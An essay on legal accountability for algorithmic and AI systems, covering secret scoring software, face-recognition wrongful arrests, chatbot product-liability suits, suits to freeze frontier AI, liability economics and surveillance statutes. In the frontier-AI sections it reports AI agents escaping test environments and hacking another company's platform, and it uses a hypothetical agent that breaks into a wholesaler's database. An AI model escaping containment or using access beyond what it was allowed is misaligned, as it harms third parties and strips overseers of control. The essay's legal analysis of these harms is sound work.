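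Grant Bauserman sued in 2015, arguing that Michigan had taken people's money without giving them a fair chance to reply. His lawyers did not need the source code to make that argument. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's highest court held by four votes to three that these people could seek damages under the state constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million that autumn. The court established a useful right, but it did so seven years after the lawsuit began, and the settlement covered only people whose property the state had seized.

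People whose private insurer relies on software cannot bring a due process claim. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and bereaved families allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off nursing care against doctors' advice. In February 2025, a federal judge held that Medicare law displaced most of their claims, but he let two proceed because the insurance contract documents said that clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions. To win these contract claims, the plaintiffs mainly need to show who or what made the decisions, which is simpler than showing how the program works.

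### What a judge could learn about a teacher's score

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) shows how hard it can be to examine a system even with a court's help. Houston's schools rated teachers partly with EVAAS, software from the private company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. In 2012 the district set a goal of removing 85 per cent of teachers with ineffective ratings. The union and several teachers sued.

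SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets, and the district had never checked the scores or paid anyone else to. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. The teachers could not prove that any particular score was wrong, but the expert's failure helped them show that nobody outside SAS could check the scores.

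The scores also depended on one another. The district had told staff that it could not correct one teacher's data without rerunning the whole analysis, which would cost money and might change everyone else's results. An expert checking one old score would therefore need every teacher's data and the code and settings used that year. A later version of the software might give a different score without showing whether the original was a mistake.

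Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the due process claim could go to trial, but he would not force SAS to publish its trade secrets. If a public body uses a secret algorithm that people cannot fairly challenge, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This is a good answer to the secrecy problem because the company keeps its code and the district has to find a method it can explain.

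Smith rejected the teachers' other main argument, that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be used at all, because the Constitution allows public bodies to use imprecise tools as long as doing so is rational. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify. The case never went to trial, and the ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a single trial judge.

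### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin's highest court had been more tolerant of secrecy a year earlier, in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted its questions.

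Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the score. The court replied that he could check his answers to the questionnaire, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. The court let judges keep using COMPAS if it did not determine the sentence and if reports included a written warning about the program's limits. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how the program worked. The court had refused to let the company behind COMPAS file a brief.

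In Houston, a teacher could lose the job over a low score, while Loomis's score was one factor among several in his sentencing. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a judge who says he would have given the same sentence anyway is hard to contradict. The written warning also gives a sentencing judge little to act on, because it says that some studies have raised doubts about the treatment of minority offenders but not how much to discount the score.

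Part of the trouble is that "biased" has several meanings. In May 2016 ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that in one Florida county COMPAS had wrongly labelled black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. COMPAS's maker answered that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims can be true, as an invented example shows.

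Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. The program catches 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, 200 of whom would not have reoffended, so it wrongly flags 40 per cent of the 500 harmless people. In group B it flags 200 people, 80 of whom would not have reoffended, so it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 800 harmless people. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect program cannot equalise all these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. A court would have to choose which kind of equality the law requires, and the court in *Loomis* did not make that choice.

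### Rejected by software

American employment law is better equipped for statistical claims. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if it didn't intend to discriminate, unless it has an adequate justification. If software passed 30 per cent of male applicants and 18 per cent of female ones, the women's rate would be three-fifths of the men's. Under a long-standing rule of thumb, anything below four-fifths is a warning sign. But a rejected applicant knows only their own result, while the employer and its software supplier hold the figures needed to show a disparity.

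*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test. Labor and Employment Law Insights recounts that Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got no offers. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He could not see how the software had ranked him, but he could point to the timing and the number of rejections.

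He sued in 2023. Workday does not employ the people it screens, so the first dispute was whether discrimination law covered it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims, on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by handing over the job of rejecting applicants. The ruling came about 17 months after he sued and was a straightforward extension of an old idea to a new kind of supplier.

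In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. Lin treated the use of Workday's recommendations as one "unified policy", although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the applicants wanted different jobs and employers may have used the software differently. Workday can ask her to break up the group after both sides have exchanged evidence. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the group could be enormous.

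During the lawsuit, in 2024, Workday bought another screening product, HiredScore, which it argued was separate technology. Lin ruled in July 2025 that the group could include people HiredScore had screened. The ruling keeps a company from escaping a case by changing products, but the experts may now have to test several systems, each with different versions and customer settings, because finding a disparity in one would not establish a disparity in another.

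The law on disparate impact is unsettled. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. Lin let the claim proceed. The federal employment regulator had supported Mobley early on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, but it later deleted the guidance it had relied on. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact. Private claimants can still sue, but without the agency they must find the money and experts themselves.

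In her latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss new parts of the case. She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside California because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. She also allowed a claim that the software used gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that few such lawsuits exist, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that employers used AI. After more than three years, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

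### From a match to a cell

Surveillance and automated decisions meet most directly in cases of mistaken identification. In October 2025 a Dodge Durango travelling at over 100 miles an hour killed three people on a Florida motorway, and the driver fled. Investigators searched Flock's plate reader network and found a Durango nearby belonging to Lindsey Isaacs, 23. She spent 13 days in jail on eight felony charges before a second team noticed that her car had no scratches. It was also a different colour from the car in the crash (Woodard, 2026, *Woman Spends 86 Hours In Solitary Confinement Due To Flock Cameras*).

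The R Street Institute blames the investigators, not the technology. That is partly fair, because the cameras had apparently recorded her car correctly. But a larger camera network also finds more innocent people who happen to drive a similar car near a crime. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm, describes another case in which Flock's system led officers to the wrong red Alfa Romeo, five miles from the crime. They arrested all three people inside, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

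Face recognition has more known victims. In June 2026, ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* reported 15 known wrongful arrests involving the technology, across ten US states. Kentucky is not one of the ten, so the count seems to omit Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose case there would bring it to at least 16. The true number is probably higher, because police have often not told defendants that they used the software, according to a *Washington Post* investigation cited by the AI Incident Database. Calculating an error rate from the count would require knowing how many arrests followed a match.

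Most of the people on the ACLU's list are black, according to INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*. That would not prove discrimination under the Constitution, which requires proof of intent. The software also varies, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* points out that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups in tests. Claimants have therefore relied mostly on the law of wrongful arrest.

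To win, they must show that the police lacked probable cause. If a magistrate issued a warrant, they usually have to prove that the officer lied or recklessly left out facts that would have changed the decision. They can do this without the algorithm's code, because the useful evidence is what the officer knew and what the warrant application included.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The software had suggested her, and the victim then picked her photograph from a lineup. Woodruff sued. Judge Judith Levy called her experience troubling but ruled in August 2025 that she had not proved a lack of probable cause. According to the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*, Levy noted that the officer had not immediately known of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out.

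A witness's identification normally counts as separate evidence, but it is much weaker after a face search. The software searches a huge number of photographs for the one most like the suspect. If the suspect isn't among them, it may return an innocent lookalike, and an honest witness may then choose that person over strangers who look less similar. INCLO reports that, of the people on the ACLU's list, police put at least seven in lineups because the software had flagged them.

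Robert Dillon makes this argument in a lawsuit over his 2024 arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He lived more than 300 miles away. A restaurant employee picked him from a lineup after a face search. Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer treated his place on a list of possible matches as a near-certain identification and did not tell the magistrate about evidence that pointed away from him. According to the ACLU of Florida, an employee had called the suspect a regular customer, and a police search of plate reader data had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant.

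Osorio's case was simpler because he says the detective relied on the match alone. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Osorio's lawsuit over an arrest for cheque fraud to proceed. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused the detective qualified immunity at this stage. The ruling is an encouraging use of an old standard, but it came early in the case, and it may not help someone like Woodruff, whose lineup appeared to confirm the match. Appeals from both trial courts go to the Sixth Circuit, so an appeal in either case could produce a rule for four states.

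A similar lawsuit is starting in North Dakota. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025, and she spent six months in jail. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is seeking $10 million from a detective and the city of Fargo. The outcome may depend largely on what the warrant application said. ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), a legal blog, notes that Clearview's own guidance treats its results as leads that need corroboration, and argues that omitting this from the application would make the case an easy one.

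Judges can also catch weak evidence before someone spends months in jail. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes how an Arizona judge in November found no probable cause and released a man arrested for drink-driving, after learning that an officer had used AI to prepare the arrest report. The release depended on disclosure of the AI use. Criminal Legal News' *Digital parallel construction* warns that police may build a case around evidence they found later, such as a confession, and never mention the software that first gave them a suspect's name. The defence then has no reason to ask for an expert.

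### What Detroit agreed to

The most detailed remedy came from a settlement. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. A face recognition search had returned his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him from a lineup. His lawyers at the ACLU of Michigan challenged the department's policies and training as well as the arrest, so the settlement negotiations could cover more than compensation.

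In June 2024 the city agreed to pay $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or only on a match and a lineup that resulted from it. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also promised to train officers in the technology's risks and to review every case since 2017 in which the police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

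The lineup rule deals with the problem that defeated Woodruff, but she was arrested 16 months before the rule existed. No judge had to decide whether the Constitution requires such a rule, so police in Fargo or Jacksonville Beach do not have to follow it. A written policy may not be enough either. According to Osorio's complaint, his local police department already had a policy of treating face matches only as leads when its detective had him arrested.

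## Lawsuits against the makers of capable AI

Someone wrongly arrested after a face match can sue the officer and the city. Someone harmed by a chatbot, or by an AI agent that breaks into their computers, usually has to sue a private company, and constitutional limits on the government do not help. If no statute covers the harm, courts apply tort law, the mostly judge-made law of civil wrongs. Common law is therefore the default for AI companies, and claimants rely mainly on negligence and product liability.

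### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused damage that the law compensates.

Manufacturers have owed a duty of care to strangers since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case of the snail in the ginger beer. Duty is harder to establish when a user of the product hurts someone else. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts seldom hold one person responsible for another's crime. One exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot company may have equally alarming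 conversations on its servers. But a therapist knows each patient, which would be difficult for OpenAI because ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025.

A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. Under a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, a company must take a precaution if the burden of doing so is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. With a general-purpose model, it is often unclear whose standard of care should apply. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who say that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off her anti-seizure medicine. They accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. A court could apply the standard for a doctor's advice or the standard for a software company, which is probably much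 easier to meet.

The main difficulty in the suicide cases is proving causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between the death and anyone else's carelessness, though they make exceptions. A chatbot may also be one influence among many. But the families have unusually good evidence, because the service may have recorded every conversation in full. OpenAI (2025) filed one teenager's transcripts with the court under seal, and his family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

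Damage is easy to show when someone dies or is injured, but negligence law usually does not cover purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship. If an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, its user may have to rely on a contract that the developer wrote.

Agents also make it harder to decide whom to sue. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find cheaper stock, and it breaks into a wholesaler's price database. The owner never asked for a break-in, and the developer did not choose the task. An employer is normally liable for an employee's wrongs at work, but software is not a legal person, so a judge would have to extend that rule by analogy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's bad advice about fares and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California statute also bars the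 defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Neither settles how a court should divide the wholesaler's loss between the shop owner and the developer.

### Product or service

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. It is strict liability, meaning that a company can lose even if it took reasonable care, though the test for a defective design is often similar to the test for negligence. Claimants can also argue that the company failed to warn of a danger.

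A design claim often depends on whether a safer design was available. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule helps people suing over a model that outsiders cannot inspect. A general-purpose model is still hard to assess, because a change that makes it safer for one person may make it worse for another. For instance, a model that refused to discuss suicide at all could not help a worried parent or a novelist with the subject.

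The families suing OpenAI focus on features around the model, which a company could change without removing the model's knowledge of a subject. Their petition, published with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), points to a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement with the user, and features that prolong conversations.

Product liability applies only if ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If courts agree, the families would be left with negligence and other claims.

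### *Garcia* and *Raine*

The most useful ruling on this question so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had become intensely attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas the chatbot expressed, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes this as extending reasoning courts had already applied to social media. Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She kept Google and the app's two founders in the case, and Tech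 Justice Law Project, which helped bring it, considers her decision about the founders especially notable.

In July 2025, Conway refused to allow an early appeal (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Conway's ruling therefore stands, but no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. No appeals court reviewed the ruling either, so other judges may follow it or ignore it.

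Settlements keep courts from setting precedents in these cases, much as lenient plea deals keep them from ruling on whether searches were legal. A family that has lost a child has strong reasons to accept a settlement, and the company avoids a ruling that could bind it in later cases.

*Raine v. OpenAI* has not progressed as far. Adam Raine died at 16 in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims, including defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. In February 2026 a California judge grouped the case with 11 others, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over.

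The group of lawsuits has kept growing. In July, lawyers expected the number to rise from about two dozen to at least 50, and Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. In August, the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases and the parties were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product.

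Grouping the cases spares the parties duplicate work and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings, but a family with a strong, early case has to wait for the rest. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a related wrongful death suit for the California proceedings. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks OpenAI knew about, and that the risk of users harming others may differ from the risk of self-harm.

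Courts can act much faster when the request is small. That same month, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within about a week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

### Asking a judge to stop frontier development

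State governments have also sued, with broader complaints. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states also cite agents that committed computer crimes, and that Iowa has a separate claim over how OpenAI tests the agents. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same arguments at the same time.

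On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves among the practices the nonprofits call unlawful.

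Much of the evidence in these lawsuits comes from statements by the companies and their executives. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI will go "really, really badly". It also describes an incident in July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later.

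California's Unfair Competition Law is a statute that prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and leaves judges to work out much of what that means. A claim that a practice is unlawful must normally show that it violated some other law, and an executive's admission that a product is dangerous does not show that. The plaintiffs must also have lost money or property, though California's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fighting the practice as such a loss.

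A freeze seems unlikely even if the plaintiffs clear those hurdles. The judge would have to define which models count as new, supervise five rival companies, and accept that developers outside the lawsuit could continue. California judges can decline to issue orders under this law that would involve them in complex policy better left to a legislature or regulator. A narrower order, such as one on how companies contain agents during testing, would be easier to justify because the July incident caused actual harm.

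The companies also face legal pressure not to slow down. A September antitrust suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The two lawsuits do not strictly conflict, since a company that obeys a court order is not conspiring with its rivals. But the antitrust suit makes a voluntary pause legally risky while other plaintiffs sue the companies for not stopping.

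### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The November plaintiffs want a court order before a disaster because damages afterwards might be worthless. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained when that worry is justified. Liability makes companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, while regulation tells them in advance what to do. Shavell compared the two on four points.

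The first factor, information, usually favours liability, because a company tends to know more than a regulator about the risks of its own work and the cost of reducing them. AI developers know far more than outsiders about their unreleased models. They know much less about how likely a catastrophe is, but regulators may know no more than they do.

Shavell's second point is that a company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to prevent the part of a harm that exceeds its assets. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the lawsuits against it. For decades, the trust that took over its liabilities has paid most victims only a small fraction of what their claims were worth.

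Companies may also never be sued, perhaps because the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. If an AI agent breaks into a database, the victim may not know whose model it was. In July, OpenAI itself took days to notice what its agents had done.

The last point, administrative cost, usually favours liability. Lawsuits are expensive, but they arise only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator must check companies that would never have hurt anyone.

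Shavell concluded that the risk of injurers being unable to pay or escaping suit favours regulation, that the other two points generally favour liability, and that society often needs both regulation and liability. Liability is poorly suited to a catastrophe but fairly well suited to chatbot injuries, where the victims are identifiable, the developer is usually rich enough to pay, and the conversations may still exist.

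### A precaution that the company declines

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $50 billion of harm, and a $100 million precaution would cut the risk to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $500 million to $250 million, an expected gain to society of $250 million for the $100 million spent.

If the disaster happens, the company loses its $2 billion in assets and the victims bear the other $48 billion in losses. The company's expected loss is $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. A managing director who cares only about money will not spend $100 million on a precaution that reduces the company's expected loss by $10 million.

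The company would need assets of at least $20 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Google and Meta have far more than that, so the example applies to a smaller developer or a larger disaster. If the harm were $5 trillion and the precaution cost $10 billion, with the same probabilities, even a company with $1 trillion in assets would decline the precaution, because it would reduce the company's expected losses by only $5 billion, compared with $25 billion for society.

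Motives unrelated to liability also matter. Real companies care about their reputations, and their staff do not want to cause a disaster.

### Four replies to the problem

The table applies several proposed solutions to the original example. For near misses, it assumes that a minor incident causing $5 million of damage has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that the precaution also halves this chance.

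| Rule | Company's expected saving | Does it pay $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $2 billion in assets | $10 million | No |
| Negligence, $2 billion in assets | Up to $20 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance for $10 billion | $60 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $50 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| Near-miss damages up to all its assets | $110 million | Yes, narrowly |
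| Near-miss damages of up to nine times the actual loss | $12.5 million | No |

Insurance works in the example because the insurer charges less if the company takes the precaution. If the insurer cannot check whether the company has taken it, neither the premium nor the company's behaviour will change. Full cover without the precaution would cost $500 million, which might drive a company with $2 billion out of the business. That could be the right result if its work is not worth the risk it creates.

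The larger difficulty is finding an insurer. Insurers base their prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and pay into a shared pool after a serious accident, and the two together provide about $16 billion. But Congress created that system, which also caps the operators' liability, and a court deciding a tort case could not set up anything similar.

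In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, he would let courts add punitive damages for the risk the company took. The July break-in might qualify. The company would pay while it still existed, and because near misses are more common than disasters, the threat of damages would be more immediate.

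In the table, Weil's proposal changes the company's decision only if a court can take nearly everything the company owns over a $5 million loss. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the actual damages will satisfy due process. The Court has also barred juries from using such awards to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's proposal would make the company pay for harm it might have caused but did not. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness. A jury would have to estimate how close the incident came to a catastrophe, which even experts might be unable to do. A legislature could remove some of these obstacles, but not the constitutional ones.

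Strict liability would free claimants from having to prove what a careful developer would have done. Courts already impose it on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are not in common use and remain seriously dangerous even when everyone is careful. Chatbots are in common use, but training a frontier model is not, so a judge could extend the rule to training without covering every office that uses AI. Strict liability would not help when a developer cannot pay the damages. It can give such a developer slightly less reason to take a precaution than negligence does, because a careful developer can still be liable.

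Some lawyers would let courts develop tort law over a series of cases before legislatures act. Chatbot litigation gives this view some support. A legislature writing rules in 2023 would probably not have thought of a chatbot's long-term memory, which is one of the features the families suing now challenge. Companies have also changed their products without a final judgment. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. The companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the lawsuits only partly explain these changes.

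Courts can learn case by case only from harms that society can survive and that happen often enough for judges to compare. This approach is reasonable for badly designed chatbots, provided that some cases reach judgment, but it makes no sense for a disaster that may happen only once and leave nobody able to pay damages.

### The American Law Institute's project

Trial judges facing these questions may soon have more guidance. In October 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The institute is drafting principles that are not binding, but courts can adopt them and legislatures can enact them.

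The American Law Institute has changed tort law this way before. In 1963 California's highest court held a manufacturer strictly liable for a defective power tool. The Institute adopted a similar rule in its 1965 summary of tort law, and most states followed within about two decades, without any action by Congress.

The Institute's 1998 definition of a product helps explain the dispute over ChatGPT. It covers mainly tangible property but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way, so both OpenAI and the families can cite it. Updated principles could give judges a common answer on what counts as a product and a way to divide responsibility between an agent's user and its developer, but they could not ensure that a company is able to pay for a catastrophe.

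## How statutes have performed

Congress passed its first full set of wiretapping rules in June 1968, six months after *Katz*. A legislature does not have to wait for a defendant to make the right argument, and it can regulate private companies, which a court can seldom do in a criminal case. But legislatures have often been as slow as the courts, and many go decades without amending a statute.

### After the Court had ruled

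The Wiretap Act of 1968 drew on *Katz* and the earlier *Berger v. New York* (June 1967), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state eavesdropping statute. That statute let judges authorise two months of eavesdropping at a time, and it didn't require a description of the conversations the police wanted or notice to the target afterwards. Congress responded to the Court's objections by setting conditions for wiretaps. Investigators must show a judge probable cause of a listed crime and explain why ordinary methods have failed or probably would. An order lasts at most 30 days, officers must try to avoid recording irrelevant calls, and the target normally gets notice later.

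These conditions are stricter than those for an ordinary warrant, and they have lasted well. They became law about 73 years after New York's police began tapping telephones, though Congress had restricted the practice in 1934.

Congress gave weaker protection to information that the Court had left unprotected. Two years after *Miller* denied constitutional protection to bank records, the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 required federal agencies to notify most customers and let them object before obtaining their records. But an agency can overcome the objection by showing that the records are relevant to a legitimate inquiry, and the Act does not bind state or local police. Congress took seven years after *Smith* to require a court order for recording dialled numbers, and the judge must grant the order if the government certifies that the information is likely to be relevant.

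Three statutes are too few to prove that Congress protects people best after the Court has done so. In 1968 Congress also wanted to help the police, because the 1934 statute had kept wiretap evidence out of federal trials and prosecutors wanted to use such evidence against organised crime.

### The 180-day line

Congress set rules for stored email in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, before most Americans had ever sent an email. Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) notes that Congress had expert help from its Office of Technology Assessment, which it defunded in 1995. The drafters expected the statute to need updating after about ten years, perhaps twenty.

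The Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for an unopened email that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, it lets the government use a subpoena or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant. This made some sense in 1986, when people downloaded their mail and storage was expensive, so a message still on the server after six months looked abandoned. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) explains that, on some readings, the Act also drops the warrant requirement once the user has opened a message.

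After Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, companies began storing people's email indefinitely. Someone who had ten years of email online in 2009 had the Act's full protection only for the last six months of it, and possibly only for unread messages from that period, though nobody had decided to give the police access to the rest.

A court dealt with the problem before Congress did. Steven Warshak ran a herbal supplement business, and investigators had obtained about 27,000 emails from his provider without a warrant. In *Warshak* (2010), the appeals court held that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent it allowed this. The ruling affected large providers nationwide, which largely closed the gap after 24 years, but the 180-day line is still in the statute.

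Reforming the Act has had plenty of support. According to Brookings, members have introduced bills to update it in every Congress for the past 15 years. The House passed the Email Privacy Act 419 to 0 in April 2016, but the bill stalled in the Senate over proposed amendments (ZwillGen, 2017). The House later passed it again, also unanimously (New America, *OTI Supports Introduction of the ECPA Modernization Act of 2017*, 2017). Regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which cannot apply for criminal warrants, had wanted an exception. *Warshak* may also have made the bill less urgent, since the companies pressing for it could already refuse to hand over email without a warrant.

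A 2015 California statute requires state and local police to get a warrant for stored messages of any age and for location data held by companies. It also lets defendants ask a court to exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking these rules. The federal Act has no such remedy for stored messages. Pell and Salgado want Congress to add one, along with a single warrant rule for all content.

Other 2026 proposals address problems that courts have only partly solved. Brookings describes one that would require a warrant whenever the government acquires phone location data, including by buying it. Another would ban searches for unknown suspects by default but allow geofences for serious crimes, with a judge overseeing each stage and a limit on how many users the police could identify. That would deal with Justice Jackson's objection to the *Chatrie* warrant without waiting for another appeal.

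Progress has been limited to smaller matters. By September 2026, the House had passed a bipartisan bill to curb orders that stop phone companies from telling customers about government demands, according to Law360's *House Passes Bill To Curb Secret Prosecutor Orders*. The Act may also have a new gap, because a judge has doubted whether it covers ChatGPT.

### A surveillance power that expires

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the 2008 provision that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not challenge. It lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress gave it an expiry date, so legislators have repeatedly had to revisit it, which they never had to do with the 1986 Act.

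The House voted down an extension of FISA Section 702 on 11 June 2026. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) noted that the provision was about to lapse for the first time. It lapsed on 12 June, but the surveillance continued because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire. The intelligence court reportedly approved the latest one in March 2026, for a year. If Congress does nothing before it expires, the government will then generally need an individual order for each target.

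The main dispute is over the FBI's searches of stored messages for information about Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The sharp fall happened under rules that did not require a warrant. The statute accounts for only part of it, because when Congress extended Section 702 in 2024, it was writing the FBI's internal approval procedures into law.

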